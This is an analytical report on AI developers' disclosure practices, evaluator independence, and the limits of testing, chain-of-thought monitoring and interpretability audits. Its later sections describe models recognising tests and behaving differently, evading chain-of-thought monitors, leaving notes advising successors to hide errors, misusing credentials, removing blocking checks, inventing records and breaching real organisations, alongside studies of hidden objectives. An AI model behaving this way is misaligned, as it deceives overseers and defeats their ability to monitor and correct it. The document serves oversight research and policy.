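| Each company has only an even chance of having tested its model | A and B, if they have tested | About 43 |
| Nobody can check the figures | All four can claim 80, so the claims are worthless | 50 |

When publishing would give away the safest company's secret, that company stays silent along with the two least safe. Customers then can't tell which silent company is protecting a good method and which is hiding a bad result. When customers don't know who has run the test, a company with a poor result can pass for one that never ran it. A company that expects to do badly also has a reason not to run the test at all.

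Customers must also notice when a company withholds information. The economists Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found in 2021 that people in laboratory games were not suspicious enough of players who did so. Alan Mathios found that before nutrition labels became compulsory in 1994, makers of low-fat salad dressings sold in American supermarkets tended to label them voluntarily, while makers of the fattiest ones did not. Sales of the fattiest dressings fell once they had to carry labels, so some shoppers had apparently not guessed that the unlabelled ones were so fatty.

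### What companies leave blank

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives some idea of how much AI companies disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities ask 100 questions about each company's main model, from the data used to train it to how people use it. A company gets a point for each question it has answered adequately in public.

| Edition | Companies scored | Companies that wrote their own report | Average score | Highest score |
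|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | None, because the researchers collected the information | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 | 41 | 95 |

The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave IBM 95 points and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but see little benefit in a very good one.

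The scores of 58 and 41 are not directly comparable, since only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same and many others became stricter. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report to the researchers also fell, from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

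Companies were most secretive about what goes into a model. On average they answered 15 percent of the questions about the size and make-up of their training data and 26 percent of those about compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3 of the 34 points for data, compute and other resources. Copyright is one likely reason, since a list of training documents could help an author sue. Anthropic settled a copyright suit by authors for $1.5 billion. Companies also said little about how people use their models.

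Companies' preference for good news is clearest in what they publish about their tests. Twelve of the 13 companies published results from capability tests. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and only three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues point out that a high capability score helps sell a model, whereas a risk report might help someone sue. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot tell how much of a good score came from the model having already seen the answers.

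IBM scored every point for data and compute, so commercial pressure does not fully explain why companies withhold information. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, written by members of the index team, concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company values it. IBM may also have had less to lose. It estimated that its 8-billion-weight Granite model cost about $10 million in total, so the details of how it was made were probably worth less to competitors than a frontier developer's would be. The developers whose models are thought to have used the most compute disclosed the least about it. The index measures openness, not safety, so a company could earn all 100 points for a dangerous model.

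### What became of the promises of 2023 and 2024

A public promise makes silence more suspicious, because readers know what the company should be able to show. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments on AI from 15 companies, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 parts and looked for public evidence that each company had carried them out by the end of 2024. On average, they found such evidence for 53 percent of the parts. OpenAI had the highest score, at 83 percent, and Apple the lowest, at 13 percent.

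All 16 companies had reported what their models could do. Eleven had published nothing adequate on how they protected model weights from theft, although they had all promised to protect them. Some of those eleven barely develop models, and others may have had good security that they preferred not to describe. The companies had mostly not promised to publish proof, so a low score in this study can mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without publishing evidence.

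Later evidence suggests some of this silence was unnecessary. When the index team asked about the same subject in 2025, 8 of 13 companies disclosed measures against theft, some of them for the first time. Wan and colleagues think a company can describe its security in that much detail at little or no risk.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks and set limits beyond which they would not develop or deploy a model. Publication is easy to check, yet 18 months later, in November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had published no framework, including all three Chinese companies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

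The 12 published frameworks commit their companies to fairly little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria based partly on practice in aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. That is a demanding standard for a young industry, but a company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. Many frameworks say that the company "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, which makes it nearly impossible to show that the company broke its word. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had become weaker between versions without a clear explanation.

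### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic, the highest scorer, made a larger change soon afterwards. Since 2023 the company had said in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported that under it Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

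Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace of development. It also thought that no company could meet some of the strictest security requirements alone. It replaced its old pledge with a promise to publish a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks.

This reasoning is consistent with the race models, in which a developer that holds back alone can lose the lead to a less careful one. But Anthropic's competitors were already well known in 2023. The pledge was meant for the moment when a pause would be expensive, and the company withdrew it as that moment came closer. Anthropic did publish the change and its reasons, as SB 53 requires, but the law does not prevent a company from weakening a promise.

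The new policy relies more on disclosure, so it matters more whether Anthropic's risk reports include unwelcome findings. Outside evaluators could help readers judge this, as long as the company doesn't decide what they may say.

### The dispute over evaluators' reports

In September 2026 Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. One person said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October in its talks with some evaluators.

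The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. One source told Reuters that the two sides had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. These measures address that worry. Control over a report does much less, since an evaluator who wanted to pass on a training method could do so in conversation. It mainly helps prevent evaluators from publishing secrets by accident, and for that a company needs only the right to remove the secrets.

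Anthropic said Reuters' description did not fit all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports. It said it usually redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

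Companies can keep a good deal of control over disclosure under either answer. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, so what the evaluator can publish depends heavily on who decides what is confidential. The agreements that followed in October and November gave METR and Apollo Research more freedom than the companies had reportedly wanted at first, though the companies kept some rights to redact. The press report and the open letter from evaluators may have helped.

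METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, conducted with the research group Redwood Research, shows how a company can influence a report without vetoing it. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments.

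METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that they had written and redacted the report differently because they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. METR had described similar pressure in its four-company pilot. This pressure can lead evaluators to soften a report even when the company hasn't asked them to.

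### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them what is missing from the records. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. At least two had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a fuller statement, in which the company said its investigation had confirmed that they mishandled information outside established procedures. OpenAI added that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group and that it had dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns.

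The researchers gave a different account. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, says in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that the company told him in person it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He says it did not specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents were thinking.

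Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean the company suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, and he denied having done so. Wang said the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out in suspicious circumstances. On 8 October the three published a letter urging the company to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

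Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and of the four companies in the table, this is the case where nobody can check the figures. OpenAI has not published its evidence, perhaps for good reasons such as the researchers' privacy. The researchers can deny sharing secrets but can hardly prove that they didn't. Both accounts could also be partly true, because someone whose job is to answer an evaluator's questions may sincerely disagree with a lawyer about how much to say.

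The dismissals could discourage other staff whichever account is correct. According to CNBC (2026), Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If employees don't know what the three did wrong, the safest course is to tell evaluators less than the rules allow. Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to cut ties with METR. That has not happened, since METR was among the four organisations OpenAI named in November.

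### When bad news arrives late

A company can also disclose an incident later than would be most useful. A portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, was breached on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

More than half of that time passed before OpenAI knew. A stricter reporting deadline would not have shortened this part of the delay, but better monitoring of its agents might have. OpenAI then chose to wait between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August it found out, before warning the government. That wait could have mattered to officials who needed to find out what had happened and close the gap.

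The reporting deadline in SB 53 might not have helped Australia. The law may not cover such a breach, and the report would have gone to a Californian office, not to the victim. KJZZ reported that by October OpenAI was reviewing several months of its agents' activity and notifying the organisations they had affected. Other victims may therefore also have heard late.

### Disclosures that hurt the company making them

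Companies sometimes publish things that make them look bad. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, with the earliest breach in April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. The disclosure undercut Anthropic's reputation as the careful company. It also came while attention was on OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, when Anthropic could have let its competitor take all the criticism.

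This counts against the view that companies always hide bad news, but Anthropic had some self-interest in disclosing. The three organisations could have found the intrusions themselves, as Hugging Face did, and Anthropic would have looked much worse if one of them had announced a breach first. The timing may also have made disclosure easier, because an admission attracts less blame when a competitor has just had a similar accident.

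OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol had left notes advising later models to hide errors is stronger evidence, since no outsider had been harmed and probably nobody would have found out otherwise. But California's attorney general has cited one of OpenAI's reports in his lawsuit. If the state's case depends partly on what OpenAI volunteered, lawyers at other companies will have noticed, and may advise writing less down.

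The overall record looks most like the middle rows of the table. Companies publish good results and some bad ones, particularly when someone else might reveal the bad ones first. They say least about subjects where disclosure could bring a lawsuit or help a competitor, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the information they withhold is about dangers.

### Giving every competitor the same duty

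Suppose two companies each have 20 serious incidents in a year. One publishes all of them and the other publishes two. A customer who compares the lists will think the first company is ten times as dangerous. If the law requires both to publish all their serious incidents, using the same definition, disclosure no longer puts the honest company at a disadvantage.

The transparency index offers some support for disclosure duties. Companies disclosed most about subjects such as their terms of use, where regulators and customers expect documentation. Companies that had signed the European Code of Practice also scored slightly higher than the others, though perhaps more open companies were more willing to sign.

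If the law only requires companies to report known problems, a company could still benefit from not looking for them, like the companies in the table that never ran the test. The law therefore has to require the tests too. It also has to cover all the important competitors, and a state law can't cover developers in other countries.

Somebody must then check that companies follow what they have published. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that outsiders should review whether a company follows its own framework. Wang and colleagues suggest a simpler step for voluntary promises. Six months after signing, each company would publish an account of what it had done. The executives who signed the White House Accord in September 2026 could do this by the end of March 2027 without any new law.

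Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July. It would create a national system in which independent organisations verify companies' safety. Andrew Freedman, whose group Fathom helped draft the bill, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on the companies for revenue might start to approve whatever they see. Fathom is not neutral, since it designed the model for this part of the bill, but METR's experience with redactions suggests that evaluators do face such pressure.

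### Making false statements expensive

A penalty deters a lie only if the fine, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds what the lie is worth. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that anyone discovers a false safety claim. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation then has an expected cost of $100,000, which would hardly deter a company trying to win a $50 million contract. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the European maximum is $600 million, and the expected cost of $60 million might deter it.

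The real deterrent is probably somewhat larger, because a company caught lying may also lose customers and face other lawsuits. Reuters noted that both Anthropic and OpenAI may soon sell shares to the public. If they do, investors could sue them over misleading statements about serious risks.

Penalties for lying also give a company a reason to say less, since it can be penalized only for what it says. These penalties work best when the law lists the subjects a company has to address, as SB 53 does in outline. Legislators could also reduce the penalty for a company that promptly reports its own incident. In American aviation, for example, pilots who report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it. A similar rule for AI would have to exclude reckless conduct, and the regulator would need to publish enough of what it learned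 for other companies to avoid the same mistake.

### Protecting employees who talk to evaluators

Employees often know about a problem before it appears in any report. SB 53 protects certain staff who go to the authorities, but an engineer who has doubts about a monitoring tool may not think them serious enough to take to the attorney general. It would be more natural to ask an evaluator who works in the same office.

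A law could let employees answer an approved evaluator's questions without their employer's permission, while still requiring the evaluator to keep trade secrets confidential. Companies could fairly object if this let staff hand over anything they liked, so the law could protect only the sharing of safety-relevant information with evaluators that have secure systems. Passing secrets to a competitor would remain illegal. The evaluator could keep its own record of each conversation, so that the company's account would not be the only evidence in a later dispute.

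Such a law could also require a company to give written reasons when it dismisses someone who has been in contact with an evaluator. The company could have to prove to a court or regulator that it would have dismissed the person anyway, as SB 53 requires for the employees it protects. OpenAI could then have shown its evidence to a judge in private, and Korbak would have learned which of his messages to METR led to his dismissal.

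## Can someone with full access tell what a model will do?

Even if employees could answer every question freely and the company handed over the weights, evaluators would still have to work out what the model will do in new situations. They can run the model on any prompt they choose, but there are too many prompts to try them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of only 20 tokens, and an AI agent at work may read many thousands of tokens.

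Engineers can often predict how a machine will behave from its design, but nobody wrote the rules inside a frontier model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, presumably has about as much access to its models as anyone. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) described AI as "grown more than designed". He compared research on the models' inner workings to neuroscience, which finds small mechanisms but doesn't fully explain the whole. He also admitted that the results of large training runs sometimes surprise the company.

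Evaluators therefore have to infer what a model will do from its behaviour in tests, the text it writes while reasoning, and the activity inside the network.

### Tests that a model can recognise

A test is a good guide to a model's behaviour only if the model behaves the same way outside it. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and researchers usually measure it by looking for remarks about testing in the model's chain of thought. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate of such remarks had risen from 2 to 20.6 percent during an experimental OpenAI training run. They also found that models took fewer covert actions when they thought they were being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness had influenced the results of some alignment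 tests by March 2026.

The distortion could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of cases when it doesn't suspect a test, but in only 0.5 percent when it does. If it suspects a test in 80 percent of test cases and 10 percent of real ones, it will misbehave in 1.4 percent of test cases and about 4.6 percent of real ones. Evaluators would underestimate the rate of misbehavior by a factor of about three.

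Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compares how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings with how they behaved in similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the agents wrote that they suspected a test in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test runs and 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones, depending on the model. Yet all six did better in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

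The results seemed to depend on what the agents thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 percent when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning itself for a trick. In a follow-up experiment, telling agents only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, while telling them the right or wrong objective changed the results substantially, in opposite directions. Hsu and Arnesen could match tests with real cases only approximately, but their results suggest that evaluators cannot correct a score with a standard adjustment and may not even know whether the score is too high or too low.

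The wording of instructions also affects what a model does. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra completed a simulated attack on targets outside its assigned task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, the behaviour became much rarer when the instructions said that anything not listed was off limits.

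Realistic tests also go out of date. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, as a threat to whether test results carry over to real use. According to Infobae, the company warns that each generation of models gets better at noticing inconsistent replies from simulated tools and obstacles that look staged. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than the earlier GPT-6 Astra, according to the OpenAI report quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mowshowitz added that GPT-6 Astra was already often aware of tests without mentioning it in its chain of thought, so counts based on such mentions are probably too low.

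One partial remedy is to build tests from real work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* uses real conversations, with identifying details removed, to estimate before a new model's release how it will behave. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). But a model may still detect a simulated tool that behaves oddly. Outsiders generally cannot repeat the exercise because users' conversations are private, though an evaluator embedded at the company might be able to.

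OpenAI also gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to search for failures. Infobae reports that the auditors found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records without telling the user. Whether an audit finds failures like these depends on how well the auditor searches.

### What a model writes while it reasons

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the main argument for reading a model's reasoning. Some 40 researchers wrote it, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The paper uses "monitorability" to mean, roughly, how well someone who reads the chain of thought can detect misbehaviour.

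The argument starts with the transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all frontier models. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers. Intermediate results can move up through the layers but not back down, so a long enough series of steps has to pass through the text, which the model reads again as input. Planning to sabotage research undetected would probably take many steps, so it should leave some text behind. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only out of habit, which is less reliable because later training could remove it.

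The written reasoning also has some chance of revealing what the model intends. Developers generally reward a reasoning model for its final result, not its reasoning, so training gives the model no direct reason to keep bad intentions out of what it writes there. Models have written phrases like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their scoring.

A model's written reasoning may be incomplete, and Korbak and colleagues did not claim otherwise. The model may write harmless reasoning and do the rest internally, and some dangerous actions need little reasoning. In April 2025, Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Later work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava,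 also described in Exame, showed that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that did not mention the hint were faithful by other measures.

For a while, the evidence on monitoring was encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that reading a model's reasoning could be far more effective than watching only its actions and final answers. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported as good news that models had little control over what their reasoning looked like.

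That changed within six months. OpenAI measures this control by asking a model to alter its reasoning in a particular way and counting how often it does so. Financial Express gives these rates for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | How often it altered its reasoning as instructed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it said that the model was harder to monitor than Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI called the decrease in monitorability "substantial" in the model's report, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. In adversarial tests, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors. Most of this evidence came from tests in which researchers told the model to evade the monitors, and OpenAI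 found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. It also said that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Astra may therefore be better behaved than Sol, but this is harder to confirm because Astra is harder to monitor.

Seeing a model's reasoning can make a monitor miss more violations. In a simulation by the AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19 percent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 percent when it also saw the full reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI did not say how many records the comparison covered or why the monitor got worse. The other model's explanations may have misled the monitor, and the institute warned that related models may share blind spots. An evaluator should probably use a monitor from a different developer than the model being checked, and run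 it both with and without the reasoning.

### Why reasoning is becoming harder to read

Pachocki gave three causes. Agents increasingly mix reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. They can also solve harder problems without writing anything down.

Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that better initial training and some changes in architecture improved what models could do without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase their control over that reasoning. They expect more intelligent systems to be harder to monitor, though they call their measures of both abilities imperfect. Inc. Russia reports that in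 some tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors.

Of the causes that make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, architecture is the one developers choose most deliberately. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only so much reasoning in one step of computation before it has to write something down. "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning that stays in the network's internal numbers. Just before Astra's release, The Information reported that OpenAI had built it with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said that if this was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* describes the change as letting models think for longer before each written token. They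 still write a chain of thought, but it may contain fewer of their reasoning steps.

Developers may be able to recover some of their lost ability to monitor a model's reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This stage uses no monitor, so it does not teach the model what a monitor looks for. Bakker and Anwar deliberately made the reasoning of three models harder to monitor, and the extra training then made it easier to monitor in all three. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a frontier model with strong incentives to finish its task quickly.

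### Looking inside the network

As a model processes text, each layer produces thousands of numbers, called activations, which interpretability researchers study. One idea is usually spread over many activations, and each activation helps represent many ideas. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on these activations, separates them into patterns that people can often label, such as "legal language" or "the user is upset". A probe is a simpler tool trained to detect one thing, such as whether a statement is false.

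In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such tools could expose a secret in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. The exercise went roughly as follows:

1. They trained a model on invented documents about errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed error was a liking for recipes with chocolate in them.
2. They trained the model to exploit some of these errors, and it went on to exploit others that it had only read about. Its hidden objective was to please the reward model, even when that made its answers worse.
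3. They trained it not to reveal this objective.
4. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model.

Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found its hidden objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and questions designed to make the model reveal it. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

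This is good evidence for giving evaluators more than chat access. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams also had the training data, which contained documents describing the errors the model exploited. An objective that arose by accident during reinforcement learning would leave no such documents. The teams also knew there might be something to find.

*AuditBench* (2026) tried the idea on a larger scale, with 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty. An AI investigator examined them with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools for asking the model many varied questions. Hidden behaviours were easier to find in models that had learned them from documents than in models that had learned them from examples, which supports the doubt about the earlier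 exercise.

Interpretability can also help check a test. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized it was being tested in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. A team that could see only the model's answers could not have run this experiment. But the result depended on finding the right internal patterns, and researchers can't be sure they have found them all.

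OpenAI now says that auditing needs methods beyond the chain of thought. Pachocki hopes to combine written reasoning with monitors that read activations, and Bakker and Anwar found that their training made probes better at predicting unsafe answers. For now, interpretability is most useful for raising suspicions that evaluators can check in other ways. Finding no warning sign is weak evidence of safety, since the danger might lie in a pattern nobody has labelled.

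### Choices that keep a model readable

Before evaluators arrive, a developer has already made many of the decisions that determine what they can see. Four policies would help, though some would cost much more than others.

| Policy | What companies have said or done | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Put no training pressure on the chain of thought | OpenAI says it tries to keep this rule, and other companies have stated an intention to limit such pressure | Longer reasoning, and one less way to correct a model |
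| Give notice before adopting an architecture that reasons without text | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI told METR they did not use one, but that was not a promise of notice | Little for notice alone, but possibly a lot of capability if the developer gives up the design |
| Preserve checkpoints and training records | Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of released models, and OpenAI is letting Apollo examine some checkpoints | Storage and security, with no loss of performance |
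| Let evaluators study internals | Anthropic and OpenAI allow some of this under their agreements | Staff time and a risk of leaks, with no loss of performance |

A developer can decide not to penalise a model for long or offensive reasoning, but indirect training pressure is harder to avoid. If a company repeatedly adjusts its training until a monitor stops flagging bad behaviour, it may select models whose bad behaviour the monitor can't detect. According to Planned Obsolescence, several companies have reported training on chains of thought by accident, so evaluators need the training records to check a developer's promise not to do this, even if the promise is honest.

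Publishing a model's reasoning could make it less informative. Korbak and colleagues feared that if users could read all of the reasoning, the company would train it to look safe. Pachocki says this concern was the main reason OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its first reasoning model, and that preventing distillation was secondary.

The policy has a drawback, because some supervision of reasoning might improve a model's behaviour. Korbak and colleagues would accept a small loss of monitorability for a large improvement. Readable reasoning also takes computing power. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI found a smaller model with long reasoning can sometimes match a larger one with short reasoning and is easier to monitor, but costs more to run. If the readable version needed 30 percent more computing, a company that spent $10 billion a year on serving customers would pay an extra $3 billion.

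Korbak and colleagues suggested that a developer who deploys a less monitorable architecture should explain the decision in the system card. By then the company has paid for the training and has a strong reason to deploy the model. Notice of the new architecture before a large training run would give evaluators time to object or to prepare other ways of monitoring the model.

The rule could be based on how much a model can do without writing text and how readable its text is. It could not depend only on whether a model writes text, because Astra does. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers two measures, legibility and coverage, which any capable language model can score with a standard prompt. The developer could notify evaluators in confidence so that competitors didn't learn the design. Anthropic's agreement with METR lets the company withhold architectural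 details, so the agreement would need an exception for this notice.

Notice also depends on staff who are willing to raise the subject of readability. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed had all worked on the 2025 paper and, according to Understanding AI, had been pressing the company to keep its models readable. OpenAI disputes any link between that pressure and the dismissals, and calls preserving monitorability "a core goal" of its research.

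If monitorability falls during training, a developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint, but only if it has kept one. A hundred checkpoints of a model with a trillion weights take up about 200 terabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing them would cost $4,000 a month, a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier training run. Protecting the hundred copies from theft would cost more than storing them. Anthropic's promise covers finished models, and no one can tell from those when during training a tendency first appeared.

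**Access to internals.** Evaluators also need to be free to use their own tools. OpenAI temporarily asked the AI Security Institute to use only OpenAI's models to process full chains of thought. The institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. The restriction was also awkward because related models may share blind spots. A company could reduce the risk of leaks by letting evaluators run an independent monitor on company premises.

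A developer could adopt the last two policies on its own without making its product worse. The first two are harder to keep alone, because a competitor that gives up readable reasoning may get a cheaper or more capable model. Pachocki wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce binding safety standards for continued development. One such standard could limit what a model may do without written reasoning, and evaluators who work at several companies would be in a good position to check compliance.
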